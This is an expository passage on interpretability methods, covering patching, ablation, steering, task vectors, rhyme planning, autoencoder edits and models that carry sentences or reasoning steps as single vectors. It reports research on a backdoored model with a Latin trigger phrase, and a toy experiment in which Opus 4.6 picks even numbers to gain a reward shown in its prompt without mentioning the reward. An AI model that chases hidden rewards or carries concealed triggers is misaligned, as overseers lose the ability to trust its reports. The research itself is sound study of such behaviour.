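Ablation removes part of a clean run to test whether the effect depends on it, whereas patching tests whether a state is enough to produce the effect. An ablation can set a state to zero, replace it with an average over many texts, or delete its component along one direction. Using an average usually disrupts the model less than using zeros, since a state of all zeros is unlike anything the model normally computes. An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the state, because there may be a second copy of the same information elsewhere in the model.

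Steering adds a chosen vector $v$ to the state, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector is often the difference between the average states for two kinds of text.

All three procedures add some change $\delta$ to a hidden state. In patching, $\delta$ is the difference between the two states. In the ablation of a direction it is minus the component along that direction, and in steering it is $\alpha v$. The same control therefore works for all of them, which is to add a random vector $r$ rescaled to the length of $\delta$:

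$$\delta_{\text{control}} = \lVert \delta \rVert \, \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

If the lengths aren't matched, an intervention could flip the answer more often than a random change just because it is larger. If random changes of the same length flip the answer about as often as the intervention does, the experiment has only shown that the model is easy to disturb.

Random vectors are a fairly weak control, though. Hidden states vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and a random vector mostly points outside them, so the later layers may hardly respond to it. A stricter control is the difference between the hidden states of two unrelated texts, also rescaled to the length of $\delta$. This pushes the state in a direction the model uses for something else.

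One can also control for the input by shuffling its tokens. Kulumba and colleagues put the nine tokens of the Latin phrase in random order and repeated their patches of single attention heads. Patching any of the 128 heads in the layers that assemble the phrase then had almost no effect. The original effects therefore depended on the order of the tokens and not only on their presence.

Their results also show why a failed probe shouldn't end a search. Linear probes trained on ordinary French and English classified the triggered states as English through most of the middle and late layers, but corrupting the last position at any layer removed the French output. The model was therefore using a signal that it represented differently from ordinary French. Corrupting that position also damaged the model's other capabilities, so the ablation alone would have been poor evidence of a signal specific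 to the backdoor.

### What a thought vector would have to do

Suppose a sweep has found a promising position at the full stop of "Nobody told Maria the train was late." A second text in the same format says "Everyone warned Ahmed that the bridge was closed." To test the position, we replace the first full stop's state with the second's and ask the model what happened. If the model uses that state, it should now say that Ahmed had heard about the closed bridge.

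If the model only starts mentioning bridges, the vector carries a topic or promotes a word. The output "Nobody told Ahmed the train was late" would be more interesting, because it shows that part of the content transferred and part came from somewhere else. To pass, the people, the event, the negation and the relations between them must all transfer together. Average accuracy over these parts is misleading, because if four parts each transfer 80% of the time, independently, all four transfer only $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of the time.

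The prompt should also vary, because a vector that makes the model write one fixed string would pass if the only task were to repeat the sentence. A vector that encodes the thought should work equally well when the model has to translate the statement, paraphrase it in words that neither text used, or answer whether Ahmed was likely to take the bridge. Repetition alone is not enough, since the crammed vectors of Kuratov and colleagues could reproduce long texts but interfered with answering questions about them.

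The model can still attend to "Maria", "train" and "late" at their original positions, which can interfere with the transplanted state's effect. To prevent this, one can patch the state into a neutral prompt or block attention to the sentence's other tokens. If the swap works only under these conditions, the vector is sufficient to convey the content, but the model may not rely on it in ordinary use. If the swap works with the original words still available, that is much stronger evidence that the model relies on the vector.

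This test should also include the role-swap sentences. A patch from "The author saved the lawyer" into "The lawyer saved the author" can't succeed by making a word more likely, because both sentences contain the same words.

### One vector for an instruction

Two papers from October 2023 came close to this kind of pass with instructions. Both used in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the model answers "Yellow".

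Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether the model compresses the examples into one vector and then applies that vector to the query. They replaced the query, "Corn", with a dummy such as "Plum", so that the vector couldn't contain anything about "Corn". They saved the hidden state at the final arrow after some layer $L$. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" without the examples and replaced the arrow's state at the same layer with the saved one, so that all information about the task had to come from that vector.

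Across 18 tasks, models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters given the vector instead of the full examples kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. Without the vector they reached 10% to 20%. The researchers chose the layer $L$ using separate data, and it was a similar middle layer in LLaMA models of different sizes.

They also ran a harder test, in which the prompt kept examples that contradicted the vector. In one case, the examples paired each letter with the next letter of the alphabet, while the vector came from examples that paired each letter with its capital. The model gave the capital 77% of the time. When the examples put verbs in the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. So the model relied mainly on the vector, even with the examples still in the prompt.

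Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from attention heads instead. They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for a task $t$, giving $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ for head $j$ in layer $\ell$. Then they gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, from which it couldn't infer the task, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The heads with the largest effect across tasks form a set $\mathcal{A}$, and the function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

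$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

In GPT-J, $\mathcal{A}$ contained 10 heads. With no examples in the prompt, adding $v_t$ about a third of the way through the network raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples. Adding the average hidden state instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%, so a test using only that average would have shown little effect.

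The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced an antonym within five tokens 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. The same vector can't contain the right answer for every word, so it must change what the model does with the word in the prompt. The vector lost most of its effect when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, which suggests that the layers after it have to carry out the task.

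These vectors pass the use test for a whole instruction, but an instruction like "give the opposite" carries little information when the model can already do the task. Picking one of 40 such tasks takes about 5.3 bits, whereas a 20-token sentence can take up to 332. Hendel and colleagues also note that they studied simple tasks with single-token answers, and that complex tasks may need more than one vector.

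### Where one vector stops being enough

That turned out to be right for a surprisingly easy kind of task. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, mixed lowercase-to-uppercase and uppercase-to-lowercase examples, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C", so the model had to switch the case of each letter. With the examples in its prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Llama always got this right. With a task vector instead, it scored 55%, usually producing the correct letter but guessing the case. Task vectors for each direction alone scored 91% and 99%.

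Their explanation is that a task vector works like a single example, formed by blending the real ones. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, one example supports only a rank-one map, $W = ab^\top$, whose outputs are all multiples of $a$. If $W$ has to send $x$ to $y$ and also $y$ back to $x$, both are multiples of $a$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1, and the only possible two-way tasks are copying and negation. This fits the experiments fairly well if antonyms are treated as roughly opposite vectors, since copying (98%) and antonyms (73%) were the exceptions that a task vector could handle.

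The derivation doesn't cover real transformers, and the full prompt didn't always work either. When translating between English and French in both directions, the model scored 54% with examples and 35% with a vector. Injecting several vectors at once raised scores on the two-way tasks by only one to two points. Still, a model may need to use the relations in a thought in both directions. From "the lawyer saved the author" it should be able to answer both who saved the author and whom the lawyer saved. A vector that lets the model answer only one of these questions would be closer to an association than to a thought.

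*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested vectors of this kind on 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The vectors transferred well between differently worded prompts, but how well they worked depended on the model. For naming a broader category (such as "animal" for "dog"), accuracy was 9% in base Llama and 90% in base Gemma. The vectors worked better where the model already had some success without them, so they seem to redirect existing abilities rather than add new ones. The accuracies somewhat overstate how well the vectors work, because Nadaf reports the best combination of layer and strength.

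Nadaf had expected to find cases where the logit lens recovered the right answer but steering failed, and found three among 72 combinations of task and model. In ten, steering worked although the lens hadn't recovered the answer at any layer of the unsteered model. A small neural probe could recover it in five of these. The vector may cause the model to compute the answer, which would explain why the lens didn't find it before steering. But in Llama and Gemma, the lens readouts hardly changed even when steering succeeded. As with the Latin trigger, a state is therefore worth intervening on even if the decoders return nothing useful.

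### A rhyme before its line

The best-known example of content that a model holds before writing it comes from a couplet. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 continues "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised, writing a line about hunger and looking for a rhyme at the last moment. Instead, at the newline before the second line, the researchers found active features for "rabbit" and "habit". (Features here are directions like those of a sparse autoencoder.)

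They then suppressed these features and injected one for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the last word of the line when they intervened at the newline, but not at the other tokens. The earlier words in the line also changed. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a transition that led to "habit" instead of to an animal.

When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The model changed the whole line to fit the new ending. But the researchers injected only the target word, whereas a thought vector would also have carried the meadow. The model added the meadow itself to get from moonlight to "green".

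Researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan.

Later work suggests that this kind of planning is real but limited. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a strict standard, under which a model plans only if a single representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that lead to it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. They represent "accountant" early enough to write "an" instead of "a", and ablating the features for "accountant" changes the output. When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large models seldom planned far ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits in other language models that resemble those in Haiku. However, the plan's position differs between models. Steering experiments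 indicate that in most open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the plan is at the last word of the first line rather than the newline, so a test that used Haiku's position could miss it.

### Editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same couplet with Claude Opus 4.6 and their natural language autoencoder. To test whether the rabbit in its description of the newline reflected something the model used, they rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt a hidden state from each version and took the difference:

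$$\Delta = \hat{h}_{\text{edited}} - \hat{h}_{\text{original}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Subtracting makes sense because both descriptions contain the same invented details and both reconstructions probably share many errors, so the difference should mostly reflect the edit. They added the difference only at the newline, at the one layer for which they had trained the autoencoder.

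At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the output was odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The vector pushed the model towards "mouse" and "house", neither of which rhymes with "grab it", so the model wasn't carrying out a different plan for a good couplet. Both words appeared in the edited description, so the vector may simply have made them more likely anywhere, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that the description has some causal connection to the output, but it is weaker evidence of a plan than the rewritten lines in Haiku 3.5.

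They also tried replacing the state with the one rebuilt from the edited description, rescaled to the original's length. This is a harder test because it keeps only the length of the original vector. The replacement didn't change the behavior of Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

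### From reward to penalty

A second edit avoids the problem of promoting a word. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, with a system prompt containing a line of code that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the code, but almost always gave an even one, such as 42, when the code was present. It never mentioned the reward in those answers, although the autoencoder's descriptions did.

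The researchers chose a single token, the bracket that closes the line of code, where the reward was prominent in the descriptions. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, so that even numbers were now penalized, and turned the edit into a vector as before, averaging over five sampled descriptions. Adding this vector at that token made odd answers much more common. A random vector had a smaller effect, and the model always answered with a number.

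The edit didn't add a number or the word "odd", so the vector can't have worked by promoting a word from the description. It must have changed something the model uses to choose its answer, which makes this stronger evidence than the mouse example. But the model may not have come to represent even numbers as penalised. The user asked for odd numbers, and the model gives them when there is no reward, so a vector that only blurred the information about the reward would have the same result. One could compare this edit with one that deletes the reward from the description without mentioning a penalty. A better test would be to change "even" to "multiple of seven" and see whether the model starts giving multiples of seven, which neither the user's request nor the model's default favors.

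The behavior is also fragile. Whether Opus 4.6 answers with even numbers depends on small details of the prompt, the size of the reward and the numerical details of the computation. The researchers say the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the model's public interface. They describe it as a toy setting, and it is best treated as a demonstration of the method rather than evidence of a stable trait.

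### Reading a failure

When full replacement failed on Opus 4.6, the model still had "rabbit" available from somewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three possible reasons their edits had limited success: the plan may matter most at another layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the autoencoder may have rebuilt the state badly.

The layer matters because later tokens read from the newline at every depth. Their autoencoder worked two-thirds of the way up the model. If the second line gets its rhyme from the newline halfway up, replacing the newline's state at two-thirds is too late, however good the replacement is. A patch can also come too early. In the model with the Latin trigger, restoring the state at the last position had little effect in the first layers, because the phrase's information arrived there only in layers 3 to 7. Restoring the states at all the trigger's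 tokens worked even in the first layers, which makes it a useful positive control because it shows that the procedure can succeed.

To find out which explanation applies, one can skip the autoencoder and patch in a real newline state from another couplet, where the model was about to rhyme on a different word. If the real state changes the ending but the reconstructed one doesn't, the reconstruction is at fault. If it fails at this layer but works at another, the layer was wrong. If it fails at every layer, but patching the states of the last few tokens together works, the plan is spread over those tokens and no single vector carries it. The success on Haiku 3.5 fits the first two explanations better than the third, though the two models may well plan differently.

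Inserting the reconstruction of the *unedited* description is a limited check. If the model then writes nonsense, the reconstruction has lost something important. But if it writes "rabbit", that is little evidence that nothing important was lost, because Opus 4.6 wrote "rabbit" even when the description contained "mouse" instead.

### When success misleads

An intervention can also work for the wrong reason, such as by pushing the hidden state outside its normal range. At a strength of 0.5, the vector added at the newline was half as long as the hidden state. If the two are perpendicular, the sum is about 12% longer than the original state and points 27 degrees away from it. The later layers may never have processed such a state in training, so their response to it may not show what they normally do. The garbled completions about mice are a sign of this.

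Patching in a complete state from a real text avoids the worst of this problem, although even that state may not fit its new context. Kulumba and colleagues measured recoveries of −5% to −20% when they patched the feed-forward networks of middle layers one at a time, which they attribute to a clash with the corrupted context rather than to real suppression of French. For steering, one can check that the new state is no further from real states than real states are from each other, that the effect appears even at low strengths, and that the model still does well on unrelated questions.

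The other trap is a *dormant pathway*, a direction that would affect the output but that the model normally leaves unused. Nadaf cites work by Makelov and colleagues, who showed that steering can operate through such pathways, disconnected from where the information seems to be. Suppose the first number in a state is +1 if the bill failed and −1 if it passed, but no later layer reads it. The second number is always 0 in practice, though later layers would write "failed" if it were 1. The model gets its answer from another token.

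Now take the direction $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. A probe along $u$ separates the two kinds of text perfectly, because the first number does. To patch only this direction, we replace the component of the "passed" state $h = (-1, 0)$ with that of the "failed" state $g = (1, 0)$:

$$h' = h + \left(u \cdot g - u \cdot h\right)u = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,u = (0, 1)$$

The model now writes "failed" because the patch took a difference in the idle number and added half of it to the dormant one. The direction has passed both a probing test and a patching test, even though the model never used it. A random vector of the same length would usually have had a smaller effect, so using one as a control wouldn't have caught the mistake.

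Replacing the complete state instead gives $(1, 0)$, a state that really occurs, and the output stays the same. If patching one direction changes the output but patching the whole vector that contains it doesn't, the effect probably comes from a dormant pathway. The comparison requires two texts that differ only in the content of interest, because replacing a complete state also transfers the topic, the style and everything else the state holds.

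## Models built to carry a sentence or a reasoning step in one vector

A failed probe or patch is hard to interpret in an ordinary language model, because nobody knows beforehand whether any single vector holds the thought. Some research models pass a sentence or a reasoning step through a single vector at a known place, so they are useful for checking whether probes and patches work.

### Predicting the next sentence as a vector

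*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model from Meta whose main network works only on sentence vectors. SONAR, the sentence embedder that ParaScopes used, turns each sentence of a text into a vector. A transformer predicts the next sentence's vector from the preceding ones, and SONAR's decoder turns the prediction into text. The SONAR networks stay frozen while the transformer trains.

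The simplest version minimised the squared distance between the predicted vector and the true one. This worked badly because a text can continue in many ways, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible vectors. If the next sentence is equally likely to be "Maria waited" or "Maria took a taxi", the average of their vectors may not correspond to any sensible sentence. This version's predictions were the closest to the true vectors, yet its stories scored 0.48 for coherence on a scale from 0 to 1. Two versions that used diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it into one possible vector, scored 0.97 and 0.94.

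A linear map from hidden states to SONAR vectors, like the one in ParaScopes, will also blend the possible continuations if it is trained to minimise squared error. Some detail may therefore be missing from the decoded paragraphs because of this averaging, even if the hidden states contain it.

A token-level model of similar size, trained on the same data, still did slightly better than the diffusion versions, with a coherence of 0.98. Barrault and colleagues then trained a diffusion version with 7 billion parameters. On news summaries, it overlapped with the human reference about as much as Llama-3.1-8B (36.5 against 35.0 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences). But it scored lower than Llama for fluency (0.77 against 0.97) and for covering the main ideas (0.46 against 0.69). The human summaries scored 0.85 and 0.59, so a higher score on these automatic measures isn't always better,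 but the model scored below the humans on both. When condensing documents of about 5,000 words to a twentieth of their length, it scored well below Llama (26.9 against 37.7).

The main gain was that the transformer could summarise news in 42 languages, including Vietnamese and Burmese, after training only on English. It slightly outperformed Llama on average across the six languages that both models officially support. Much of this is due to SONAR, which gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors. The result still shows that a network can work with the content of these vectors when the original wording was in a language it never trained on. The model also needs less computation than a token-level model for long texts, unless the sentences are very short. Meta acknowledged that there was "still a long path" to the performance of leading language models (quoted in InfoQ, 2025).

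Barrault and colleagues also found that some SONAR vectors are fragile, in that a small change can destroy the meaning of the decoded text. The most fragile 5% mostly came from text such as links, identifiers and numbers. But fragility also depends on the decoder. When they fine-tuned the decoder on vectors with added noise, its reconstructions of ordinary web text improved from 75.7 to 87.5 BLEU and became much less sensitive to noise. The encoder hadn't changed, so the original decoder had been failing to recover content that was already in the vectors.

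Later models keep the sentence vectors but change the training. *SONAR-LLM* predicts a SONAR vector, passes it through the frozen decoder and trains on the errors in the resulting words, which removes the need for diffusion. Qiu et al., in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, extend the original design to images and video. They report that their model matches leading vision-language models on captioning and answering questions, and does better in 61 of the 62 languages tested. *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* (2025) adapts a pretrained token-level model to predict sentence embeddings. Its SentenceLens tool decodes the adapted model's intermediate states into sentences.

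### Compressing sentences but still writing in tokens

*Text Compression for Efficient Language Generation* (Gu, Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2025) makes a smaller change to a standard transformer. In its model, GPTHF, tokens in the lower layers can attend only to their own sentence. The vector at each sentence's last token becomes the sentence's embedding, and the upper layers get one such vector for every earlier sentence. When the model continues "Nobody told Maria the train was late. She", everything it can use about Maria has to come from the first sentence's vector.

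This bottleneck made GPTHF clearly worse at predicting text. Gu and colleagues compared it with ordinary transformers of the same size, trained on the same 10 billion tokens. GPTHF's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was about 5 points higher. The 24-layer GPTHF did only about as well as the ordinary 12-layer model.

In return, GPTHF can store the embedding of a finished sentence and skip the lower layers for it from then on. This cut the number of operations by up to a factor of ten and the running time by up to a factor of three. However, neither GPTHF nor the ordinary transformer it was compared with used key-value caching, a standard technique that lets a transformer avoid reprocessing earlier tokens, so the advantage in practice could be much smaller. GPTHF often repeated itself without finishing its sentences, but so did the ordinary models, which suggests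 the cause was their small size or short training.

A sentence bottleneck doesn't always make predictions worse. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, present a model called Thought Gestalt, which takes its sentence vector from the end-of-sentence token at layer 7:

$$m = W_{\text{sent}}\, h_{7,\text{end}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{sent}}$ is trained along with the rest of the model. A memory holds the vectors of the last 40 sentences. Tokens in the next sentence can attend to these vectors but not to the earlier words. With 85 million parameters and 50 million training tokens, Thought Gestalt reached a perplexity of 23.2, compared with 24.0 for a matched GPT-2. The advantage was smaller with blocks of a fixed number of tokens instead of sentences.

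The two results are hard to compare because GPTHF trained on 200 times as much text. It could also matter that GPTHF embeds each sentence without access to earlier ones, so it can't use them to determine who "she" refers to. Thought Gestalt can use its memory while processing a sentence.

Thought Gestalt matters for the search because it is trained only to predict the next token. Training uses prediction errors in later sentences to adjust how the model forms the vectors for earlier ones, and the model's lower perplexity depended on this. Next-token prediction can therefore train a useful sentence vector when later text can access the sentence only through that vector. The topic and the names might account for most of the drop in perplexity, so the drop doesn't show that the vector holds the whole thought.

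Other models add a unit larger than a token without making it a bottleneck. *Context-level Language Modeling by Learning Predictive Context Embeddings* (2025) predicts a vector for each fixed-length chunk, and *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) predicts a discrete code for each group of tokens. Both still model individual tokens, so they are less useful for checking a search tool.

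### Feeding a hidden state back in

Language models usually solve hard problems better when they write out their steps. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) replaces the written steps with vectors. Its method, Coconut, uses the last layer's hidden state as the next input, where an ordinary model would choose a word and use that word's embedding. After a fixed number of these vectors, which the paper calls *continuous thoughts*, the model returns to writing words.

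Training starts with written solutions. The next stage replaces the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, and each later stage replaces one more step in the same way. The loss covers only the remaining text. Hao and colleagues point out that this trains a continuous thought to help predict the text that follows, not to compress the step it replaced.

They trained GPT-2 on school mathematics (GSM8k) and two sets of logic puzzles (ProntoQA and ProsQA). The table shows accuracy in percent.

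| Training | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out its steps | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answers directly | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's stages, with pause tokens | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

A pause token gives the model an extra position to compute at, but its input embedding is always the same, so it can't pass on a result the way a continuous thought does. On both sets of puzzles, pause tokens did as well as continuous thoughts, within the margin of error. The vectors that Coconut feeds back may therefore contain little that the model needs for these puzzles. On GSM8k, however, continuous thoughts scored 10 points higher than pause tokens, and applying the unembedding to the first continuous thought often gave an intermediate number from the calculation.

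Hao and colleagues also argue that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once. In one puzzle, they made the model write in words after its first thought, and it spread probability over several options, with 33% on the most likely. After a second thought, it put 87% on a step that followed from a different option. This is consistent with a search that tracks several options, but any hidden state that predicts a word spreads probability over alternatives. If Hao and colleagues are right, decoding a continuous thought into one sentence will miss most of what it holds.

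*CODI* (2025) trains continuous thoughts by distillation. The same model learns both as the teacher, writing out its reasoning, and as the student, using continuous thoughts instead. The loss is a weighted sum of the teacher's task loss, the student's task loss, and a term that pulls the student's hidden state at a key token just before the answer towards the teacher's, but no term assigns reasoning steps to particular thoughts.

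*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) compares its system with Coconut and with SoftThinking, a newer method that feeds back a mixture of word embeddings weighted by their probabilities. Because the words and weights in each mixture are known exactly, it would make a simple first test for a decoder.

### What probes found in the continuous thoughts

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined CODI on a task where every intermediate step has a known value. The model gets numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and has to compute

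$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 4, 9 and 6, the intermediate result $s_2$ is $4 \times 9 + 1 = 37$. The answer is $37 \times 6 + 1 = 223$, which leaves 23. The model was a transformer with three layers and six continuous thoughts.

With three inputs, the thoughts did contain the intermediate result. The logit lens gave it an average probability of 36% to 71% at each of the six thoughts, and linear probes recovered it with near certainty. The last input couldn't be read from any of the thoughts. It went straight to the answer position, where the model combined it with the intermediate result.

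To test whether the model used the thoughts, Liang and Pan changed the second input and then restored single hidden states from the original run. Restoring the state after the second layer at the marker that opens the thoughts brought back every correct answer. Restoring the first thought brought back about 80% of them and restoring the second about 70%, but restoring a later one brought back none.

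Another experiment suggests that the model can use some of the later thoughts. When Liang and Pan blocked attention from the answer position to all of the thoughts and their opening and closing markers, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Reopening any one of the first four thoughts restored most of the accuracy, so the third and fourth thoughts hold a usable copy of the number. Patching them probably failed because the marker and the earlier thoughts still held the wrong number, and the model used those instead. A probe could also read the last two thoughts, but they failed both tests, so the model seems not to use them.

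With four inputs, the model formed both intermediate results, but with five or more, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. Six thoughts would have been enough for the three intermediate results of a five-input problem, and on 32-input problems, adding up to 20 thoughts didn't produce a longer chain of results.

Liang and Pan attribute this to how much of the calculation's history the answer depends on. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 can give only five different results, so ten possible earlier values lead to each one, and the model no longer needs to distinguish among those ten. By their formula, about 59% of the possible inputs merge earlier values like this. If the modulus is a prime number such as 41, no input does, and the answer depends on the whole history. With prime moduli, the model's accuracy dropped sharply, and the last intermediate result could no longer be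 read from the thoughts. This was probably because the model had largely failed to learn the task, rather than because of a fault in the probes.

This was a tiny model on an artificial task, although Liang and Pan got similar results on a second task without modular arithmetic. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies the causal structure of continuous thoughts in larger models, using Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

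### Using these models as positive controls

If a search tool fails on a positive control, where the content is known to be present, its failure on an ordinary model is only weak evidence that the content is absent. Suppose we think it 50% likely that an ordinary model's full stop holds a sentence's content in the same form as the control's vector, and the tool never reports content that isn't there. A failure on the ordinary model lowers that probability to 9% if the tool finds the content in 90% of controls, but only to 44% if it finds the content in 20% of them.

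The candidates have different weaknesses:

| Model | Where the vector is | Weakness as a control |
|---|---|---|
| Large Concept Model | The input for each sentence | A separate embedder made the vector |
| GPTHF | Each sentence's last token, after the lower layers | Small, and may have left out much of the sentence |
| Thought Gestalt | The end-of-sentence token at layer 7 | The same |
| Coconut | The last layer at each thought | On logic puzzles, the vector may hold little |
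| CODI | The last layer at each thought | Intermediate results, not sentences |

The design determines where the content can be but, as the pause tokens show, doesn't guarantee that it is there. Checking this requires evidence that doesn't depend on the tool under test, which is fairly easy to get with GPTHF. After "The lawyer saved the author.", one can add a sentence that depends on who saved whom and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "lawyer" and "author". If the model reliably favors the right word, including for the reversed and passive versions, the roles must have come through the embedding, and a probe that can't find them there is at fault.

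Gu and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers to compare with GPTHF, using the same architecture, size and data and changing only which tokens can attend to which. One could train the same linear reader on GPTHF's sentence embeddings and on the ordinary model's hidden states at full stops, using a sweep to choose the ordinary model's layer. If the reader recovers the roles only from GPTHF, the ordinary model probably doesn't gather them at the full stop in a form that is as easy to read, though they could still be spread over several tokens.

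If the reader succeeds on both models, the result on the ordinary model is itself the evidence about that model, and the control adds little. Success on GPTHF alone is no reason to expect a thought vector in an ordinary model, because GPTHF had to put whatever it needed from a sentence into that vector, while an ordinary model can still attend to the earlier words. Even a model built with a place for such a vector needs suitable training to put useful content in it. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut without the gradual stages, it did no better than a model that answers directly. When Liang and Pan removed both the teacher's task and the distillation from CODI, the model still produced its thought vectors, but the intermediate results disappeared from them.
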